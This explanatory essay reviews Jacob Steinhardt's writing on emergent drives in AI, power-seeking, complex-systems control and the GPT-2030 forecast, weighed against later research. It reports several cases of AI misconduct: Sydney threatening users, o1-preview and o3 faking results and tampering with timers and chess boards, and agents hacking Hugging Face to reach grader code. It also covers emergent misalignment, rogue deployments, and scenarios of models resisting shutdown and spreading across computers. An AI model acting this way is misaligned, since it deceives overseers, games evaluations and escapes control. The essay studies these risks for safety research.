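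Some unwanted drives come from reward hacking. Steinhardt cites studies in which chatbots trained to be helpful also helped with harmful requests, and recommendation systems changed the tastes of simulated users to make those users easier to please. Each hack needed an ability, such as knowing how to do the harmful thing, so new abilities can make new hacks possible.

Other drives can appear without earning any reward. A complex task requires many sub-skills, and these may generalise badly in a new situation. Steinhardt compares this to domestic cats, whose ancestors hunted to survive and which still kill birds even when well fed. He explains Sydney's behaviour similarly. Its insistence that the year was 2022 might have come from a useful drive against misinformation, combined with manipulative tactics from the pretraining text. Sydney also threatened users who revealed its private instructions,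 perhaps because an instruction not to disclose them had turned into a drive to stop anyone from disclosing them. He was less sure why it declared its love for the journalist Kevin Roose and urged him to leave his wife, although Roose had asked it about its "shadow self".

Steinhardt presents these as guesses, and transcripts alone can't confirm them. Drives are also hard to study because they show up only in long interactions. Steinhardt therefore relies instead on behavior seen in single answers, such as the sycophancy that Perez's team measured, and calls such behaviors tendencies rather than drives.

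### From drives to power-seeking

Most drives should turn out to be self-limiting, just as thirst stops after a drink. Training on varied tasks should limit a model's drives in a similar way, because a drive that dominated its behaviour would hurt its performance on other tasks. An assistant that corrected misinformation at every opportunity, for example, would irritate someone who wanted a short story, and raters would mark it down.

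Steinhardt lists three exceptions. A drive may be so widely useful that nothing in training restrains it, such as a drive to convince people that the system is useful and benevolent. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks may remove a limit that broader training had created. Finally, a rarely active drive may help whenever it is active in training but do harm elsewhere. For example, a drive to stop harmful information from spreading could lead a model to refuse dangerous requests in training and later to threaten users.

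Steinhardt expects that without countermeasures, systems will have at least some unregulated drives, and he thinks one of them could come to dominate. The danger then comes from convergent instrumental subgoals, which Stephen Omohundro described in 2008. These are aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with almost any final goal. Even a system meant only to discover new facts about physics could benefit from more money, equipment and computing power.

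In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises attempts to prove this kind of claim. He separates three claims: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

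One of the theorems he examines, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, shows that under most ways of assigning rewards to states, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so most such agents avoid it. Thorstad replies with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would go there. So either counting states is a poor guide to what real agents value, or designers can easily keep most agents harmless by adding a Dreamland.

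Steinhardt doesn't rely on these theorems, and Thorstad doesn't rule out informal arguments like his. Thorstad's distinction still applies, because Steinhardt moves quickly from power being useful to systems seeking it. He would have to answer that the drive is unregulated, since a system dominated by one drive has no competing concerns to restrain it. His argument therefore depends mostly on the three exceptions, which he supports with plausible examples but little data.

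His conclusion also doesn't follow from his definition alone. A drive need not involve a goal, and a system without a goal has no use for power. The cat hunts birds, but it doesn't acquire resources so that it can hunt more of them. An unwanted drive leads to power-seeking only if the system can also work out that resources would help and plan how to get them. The October argument therefore depends on the kind of optimization that the February essay predicted.

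### Reward hacking in later models

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a LessWrong post, collects cases from models that developers had trained heavily with reinforcement learning. Researchers at Palisade asked several models to beat a strong chess engine, and OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 sometimes replaced the engine with a dummy or overwrote the board with a winning position. METR asked o1-preview to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. After some failed attempts, o1-preview copied the original model and added random noise to make it look fine-tuned. During an OpenAI training run, a model that had to make software tests pass wrote a fake version of a missing library, then replaced 19 other files with stubs.

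METR also found attempts at reward hacking in 1% to 2% of o3's runs on two sets of tasks. In one run, o3 had to write faster code for a graphics chip. It took the answer from the reference solution and later tampered with the timer so that it could record any speed. In a code comment, it called its approach a "cheating route".

These hacks take several steps, and some involve explicit reasoning about the scoring, which is what Steinhardt feared from stronger optimizers. The post offers two explanations. Reinforcement learning may teach persistence and reward some hacks directly, and earlier models may have been too weak to carry out such hacks. The examples can't distinguish between these explanations, because the models with the most reinforcement learning were also among the most capable. Nearly all the cases involve programming, where a score is easy to compute and sometimes easy to fake.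 A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), nevertheless treats the problem as systemic and cites evidence that hacking generalises.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

The best experimental support for Steinhardt's idea of badly generalising sub-skills comes from research on emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves and advocated the eradication of humans. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models fine-tuned on secure code did not do this, and neither did models whose training examples requested insecure code for teaching purposes. Since the teaching examples also contained insecure code, whether the harmful behaviour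 spreads seems to depend on what the code implies about the writer's intentions.

Reward hacking can cause the same effect. Domingues and colleagues list it among the known causes, citing Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) and an earlier study that used harmless tasks. This connects Steinhardt's two sources of unwanted drives, which he treated separately. A model can learn a hack because training rewards it, and the habit can then spread to situations where it brings no reward.

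Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the GPT-4o result but found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In a second test with medical training data, stopping training early prevented a spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. They conclude that good training practice can prevent emergent misalignment. That seems too optimistic, since early stopping failed in a third of the medical cases and larger models were more susceptible.

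Misbehaviour is also hard to measure. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways. They also point out that many tests do not distinguish a malicious answer from one given by a model that fine-tuning has made less capable. Most of these tests score separate answers, so in Steinhardt's terms they show tendencies. They do not show whether a fine-tuned model would keep pushing towards a bad outcome if someone resisted.

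### The February forecast

At the end of the February essay, Steinhardt put the probability above 50% that emergent deception and emergent optimization would both lead to reward hacking in future models. This has arguably happened. The o1-preview model's simulated fine-tuning fits his definition of deception, since the model presented a fake result instead of doing the work, and the chess and software hacks required planning over several steps.

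The forecast set no date or minimum frequency, so a few clear cases are enough to satisfy it. The part about deception was also fairly safe, because Steinhardt believed that simple forms were already visible when he wrote. The part about optimization was riskier, because he had little evidence of planning in language models and the systems he could point to mostly answered questions. He was less specific about the cause, and expected both abilities to emerge with scale. But the clearest hacks came from models that were also trained with much more reinforcement learning, and nobody has yet shown how much scale and reinforcement learning each contributed.

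## Complex systems, misuse and the difficulty of control

In the April essay, Steinhardt argues that developers often can't reliably find and remove unwanted drives. Complex adaptive systems such as ecosystems, markets and cities respond to attempts at control in ways that planners don't intend, and he thinks deep neural networks are systems of this kind. If he is right, the usual engineering methods will help but won't be enough to make AI safe.

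He gives the example of a city that builds highways to reduce congestion. The extra capacity attracts new drivers, and congestion ends up worse than before. The engineers may have built the roads perfectly, but the planners assumed that the number of drivers would stay the same.

Steinhardt attributes such failures to emergence and feedback. He uses "emergence" a little more broadly here than in his February essay, to mean behaviour at one scale that is hard to reduce to behaviour at a smaller one. Feedback means the parts of a system keep influencing one another. Together, emergence and feedback make it hard to trace a failure to one faulty part, and a small intervention may have a large effect or none.

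Three standard engineering tools work less well in complex systems. Testing usually makes a component reliable, but a government that tests a public message before spreading it everywhere may still provoke a backlash. Modularity keeps parts separate so that faults don't spread, but it breaks down when the parts adapt to one another, as in Steinhardt's example of the branches of the US government, which have found ways to extend their power. Redundancy usually protects a system, but it also protects behaviour that someone wants to remove, so a city that diverts traffic from one street may just move it to the next.

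Complex systems can also behave as if they had goals that nobody chose. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people grew less careful when cases fell and more careful when cases rose. This kept the number of people each patient infected close to one, and many policies had surprisingly little effect.

### Are neural networks like ecosystems?

Neural networks resemble other complex systems in some ways. They often learn several copies of the same function, new abilities appear as they grow, and researchers did not notice some behaviours, including sycophancy, until they ran large automated tests. But unlike drivers, bacteria and firms, the neurons in a network don't individually adapt to an intervention.

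Steinhardt replies that groups of neurons might act like agents even if single neurons don't. He compares this to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which a compulsion can seem to defend itself because the patient keeps finding reasons to obey it. He also points to feedback from outside the network. Users try to get round a chatbot's safeguards, and a style favoured by an AI writing assistant may spread and end up in later training data. This second argument is much stronger than the speculative one about groups of neurons, because it requires only that people react to the model. Users' ratings have already pushed GPT-4o towards flattery.

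One LessWrong commenter, who rejected most of the essay, called its thesis partly circular, because people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand, and they will struggle to control what they don't understand. Steinhardt avoids this by defining a complex system only as one with many parts that adapt to their environment and to one another. His thesis is then an empirical claim, but he supports it almost entirely with examples of failure. As the commenter pointed out, he doesn't ask how much worse the US government would have behaved without separate branches.

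The commenter also found phrases such as "interactions and feedback loops" too vague to explain why things go wrong. *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)* (Ammann, 2023), a dialogue, opens with a similar suspicion that complex-systems thinking "is usually a trap".

The same commenter makes a better objection: most of Steinhardt's examples stop after one attempt at control, but feedback from each attempt gives planners information for the next. The blog The Roots of Progress makes a similar case using infectious disease. A few antibiotics disrupt mechanisms that many bacteria share, and vaccines work against some of the pathogens that once caused a large share of deaths. Bacteria still evolve resistance, but people have become far safer over about 150 years. This is a good reply to the claim that complex systems are uncontrollable. It is less reassuring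 where a single failure could be irreversible, because societies survived many failed attempts to control disease before they succeeded.

Developers can also examine and change a neural network in ways that no doctor can with an epidemic. In "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that being able to read and change every weight in a network makes control much easier, and they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Byrnes (2023) welcomed their arguments in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, but he is much more pessimistic. Developers can read the weights without understanding them, as the limited success of Lindsey's team in interpreting Claude 3.5 Haiku illustrates. But they can copy a network, repeat the same situation thousands of times, and undo a change that goes wrong. They lose some of this advantage after release, because restoring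 an old model doesn't undo the habits people have formed around the new one.

Steinhardt disclosed that GPT-4 had produced his examples of complex systems and helped with the lessons. The commenter took this as evidence that such models are relatively easy to control. It is some evidence, but only about a harmless task in which the model had nothing to gain by disobeying. Steinhardt conceded that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in deep networks, but he expected them later.

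### Lessons for training

Steinhardt advises developers to replace gradual incentives towards bad behaviour with "sharp cliffs". A low dose of an antibiotic leaves some bacteria alive to evolve resistance, so doctors should give enough to kill them all by a wide margin. Developers make a similar mistake if they start with error-prone raters and improve oversight gradually, because the model can learn to fool the weak raters and then get a little better at it each time the raters improve. With strong oversight from the start, successful deception would require a large departure from what the model already does, so training might never find it.

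His February essay implies a drawback to this advice. Strong oversight also removes the mild cases of deception that would have warned developers, so any deception that does appear may be sudden and already skilled. The advice still seems worth following for a model that learns only by reinforcement, but less so for one that can reason about whether raters will catch its deception.

The advice also assumes that strong oversight is available. Another LessWrong commenter doubted that "high-quality oversight" can exist once a model is much more capable than its overseers, and thought such oversight could only delay the moment when the model departs from what people wanted. *Oversight Assistants* partly answers this objection with a small model that was fine-tuned to write explanations and did better than GPT-4, which is probably about ten times larger. An overseer may therefore not need to match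 the general ability of the system it checks. But this was one narrow task, and a language model scored the explanations. As a reader pointed out, training against such a judge can produce explanations that only sound good.

Steinhardt also suggests that some systems should not be built, or only with a very strong justification, as with dangerous self-replicating organisms in synthetic biology. He thinks safety should start in pretraining, because large safe systems usually develop from small safe ones and fine-tuning is unlikely to repair a model that already has unsafe goals. He would teach models early to accept shutdown and to flag their own bad actions, and would leave tool use until fine-tuning. However, the research on insecure code suggests that a little fine-tuning can also make a previously well-behaved model behave badly.

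Finally, Steinhardt would train models to stop pursuing a variety of goals after a certain point, hoping they would learn to have limited aims in general. This would address the unregulated drives described in the October essay, but he offers no experiment to show that the lesson would generalise.

### Diversity and feedback in recent work

Two more of the lessons, diversity and avoiding runaway feedback, are relevant to research from 2026. Companies tend to deploy many copies of one model, or several models built on the same base. Steinhardt argues that a more varied population would be safer, because if one model had an unwanted goal, others without that goal might act to stop it. He adds Dan Hendrycks's caveat that competition among AI systems with different goals could make the whole population behave worse.

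Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, provide evidence for the caveat. They compared one agent serving a whole group of users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. None of the users had a bad goal. In one task, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, but teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30%, and only 7% when they couldn't communicate. In larger teams, many agents never acted.

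The comparison varies the number of agents and reports each model's results separately, so it doesn't show whether a mixture of models is safer than copies of one model. It does support the commenter who thought repeated attempts at control would help. In a simulated clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to stop offering urgent patients alternatives to a same-day appointment, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. The success rate of the Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. However, the fixes differed from task to task, and the researchers knew what a good outcome looked like.

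*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) comes closer to testing diversity. Groups of nine identical agents chose where to send requests and could complete up to eight jobs. With OpenAI's Sol model, the average rose from 6.00 jobs to 7.25 when each agent saw a different number in its prompt, and fell to 5.12 when all nine saw the same number. Gemini agents also did best with different numbers, while Haiku agents made the same choice in every condition. The overall share of requests to each place hardly changed, so the groups gained because agents within a group stopped making the same choice. However, this diversity came from the agents' inputs, and copies with the same unwanted goal would still share it.

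Steinhardt warned about feedback in systems that improve themselves. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic considered a version of this risk in which AI speeds up AI research, relying partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration.

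Even a substantial acceleration wouldn't show that feedback was making progress grow without limit. Suppose each unit of progress produces a further g units by speeding up research. The total is then 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g) if g is below 1. At g = 0.5 total progress doubles and then levels off, but at g = 1 or above it grows without limit. We can't tell from one estimate of the pace whether the feedback has levled off or is in the early part of explosive growth.

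### How misuse could worsen misalignment

In the October essay, Steinhardt compares misuse of AI to nuclear weapons. He compares misalignment, where developers cannot make a system behave as they wish, to pathogens, which adapt and copy themselves without anyone designing them to. His examples of misuse include mass surveillance, cyberattacks and help for terrorists. He also worries that autonomous weapons would let a leader wage war without soldiers, who can refuse an unlawful order. AI is harder to regulate than nuclear weapons because it has many uses and is easy to copy.

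Steinhardt expects some of the largest risks to come from a combination of misuse and unwanted drives. Misuse often calls for more aggressive objectives than being helpful to a user. For example, a government that used AI for an attack like North Korea's 2014 hack of Sony might train the system to infect new targets and copy itself. Those habits could become general drives, and the system could then spread far beyond the original target. People who misuse AI are also likely to take fewer precautions.

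The point about objectives applies mainly to attackers who train a model specifically for their attack. Many would instead use an existing model with its safeguards removed, which is dangerous but doesn't necessarily give the model new drives. As an example of carelessness, Steinhardt notes that Sydney behaved much worse than GPT-4. This suggests that poor development practice matters, but Microsoft had no malicious aim, so the example is better evidence about hurried companies than about criminals.

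### The GPT-2030 forecast

The harm either problem could do depends on how capable the systems are. In June 2023, Steinhardt used measured trends to forecast the abilities of "GPT2030", a hypothetical language model. He expected it to be superhuman at programming, hacking and mathematics, and to process words about five times as fast as a person.

Steinhardt also estimated that the computation needed to train a large model in 2030 could run copies of it for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, compared with about 3,400 years for GPT-3. He expected training in 2030 to use roughly 33,000 times as much computation as training GPT-3 did, while the computation needed to run the model would grow only with the square root of that, or about 180-fold. The ratio of training to running computation would then also rise about 180-fold. GPT-3 was about four times larger than was ideal for the computation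 used to train it, so the estimate becomes 3,400 × 180 × 4, or about 2.5 million years. He lowered this to 1.8 million, partly because developers might run out of text to train on.

Steinhardt corrected a related figure after Tom Davidson noticed a mistake in it. Steinhardt had written that 1.8 million copies could be replaced with 360,000 that work 25 times as fast. The correct number is 14,400, because under his rule an organisation can replace 125 copies with one that works 25 times as fast.

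Steinhardt's forecast for mathematics looks too cautious about timing. He expected GPT2030 to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. Paliskara and colleagues mention that OpenAI has since used many agents working together to obtain a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. No human had found this result despite a million-dollar prize. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis called AI's mathematical results up to that point "conceptually stale", because they were counterexamples and similar constructions, assembled laboriously from known pieces. But Steinhardt forecast skill at settling problems already stated, so the result counts in his favour even if Ruthenis was right about its novelty.

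AI systems can now hack real targets. METR investigated a case in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Steinhardt's readers disagreed about whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, and one such case doesn't settle the question. Several thought defenders would gain more, since they could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Others replied that many people run old software that nobody patches.

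Another reader had predicted that these abilities would arrive early, arguing that if GPT2030 would greatly speed up AI research, its predecessors would speed it up too. A sceptic called xuan doubted that the superhuman abilities would arrive at all, because transformers often learn shortcuts instead of general procedures and more data wouldn't fix that. The Navier–Stokes result is hard to reconcile with xuan's conclusion. But xuan also said that such a forecast should assume better algorithms as well as scale, and the later gains from reinforcement learning support that.

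### Four disaster scenarios

The scenarios in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* assume a stronger system with human-level planning, which Steinhardt expected around 2035. In one, a user asks a model to collect everything it can find about physics and leaves it running for weeks. Gathering information becomes an overriding drive, and the model takes over other computers and disrupts infrastructure to prevent its shutdown. In another, firms let AI make business decisions and push it to be as ruthless as the rules allow, until one system tries to eliminate every competitor by force.

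The cyberattack scenario extends the Sony example. Some copies of the attacking system lose their restriction to one target, spread faster than the rest, and lock people out of digital devices around the world. In the only scenario of pure misuse, terrorists use a stolen biology model to develop a deadly virus.

For each scenario, Steinhardt estimated a 3% to 20% chance that "something like it" is possible. The chance that it happens is lower, because a system would also have to attempt it and succeed. He found the competition and cyberattack scenarios most plausible and the virus scenario least plausible. Two biology experts he consulted thought his exact virus scenario was probably infeasible, but that other routes to a less deadly outbreak were more feasible.

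Steinhardt also checked whether a rogue model could run thousands of copies of itself on hijacked personal computers. The copies would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second on specialised chips, but engineers told him that scattered consumer machines would be about 1,000 times less efficient, which raises the requirement to about 10²¹. His largest estimate of what such a network could supply was just under 10²⁰. He thought smaller data centres were a more likely target. Working through such difficulties moderately lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

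One reader asked how a single user could change a model that serves hundreds of millions. In the physics scenario, the drive builds up within one long run, as the model continues the pattern of its own earlier outputs. A harder objection to answer is that continuing a pattern of searches would produce more searches, and it's unclear why it would produce a new method such as hacking. Another reader found a lone rogue agent implausible and expected people to hand over economic power willingly over some years, which is close to Steinhardt's competition scenario.

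*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a more recent set of scenarios, also includes catastrophic misuse, but its author worries particularly about concentration of power and is wary of restricting advanced AI to a few actors. Restricting access is the natural response if careless actors are the main danger, but Steinhardt recognises that it has risks too. He expects surveillance and military risks if few actors have advanced AI, and the spread of dangerous technology if many do.

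### Careful and careless developers

No documented incident clearly shows misuse and misalignment combining in the way Steinhardt feared. The closest is the Hugging Face hack. According to one forum commenter's account, the agents worked together, and the reason they gave most often was to get their grader's source code and learn to trick it. The incident involved a cyberattack and unwanted behaviour but no malicious user, so it looks more like reward hacking that reached the outside world.

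Steinhardt thought developers could probably solve misalignment if they worked hard enough, which would leave more of the risk with incautious actors. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study found that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge.

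Steinhardt's claim assumes that careful developers can control misalignment, and METR's finding suggests that the leading developers had not yet done so. Those developers also have the most capable models first, before anyone knows which precautions are enough. His claim is more convincing for models whose problems developers already understand than for the newest ones.
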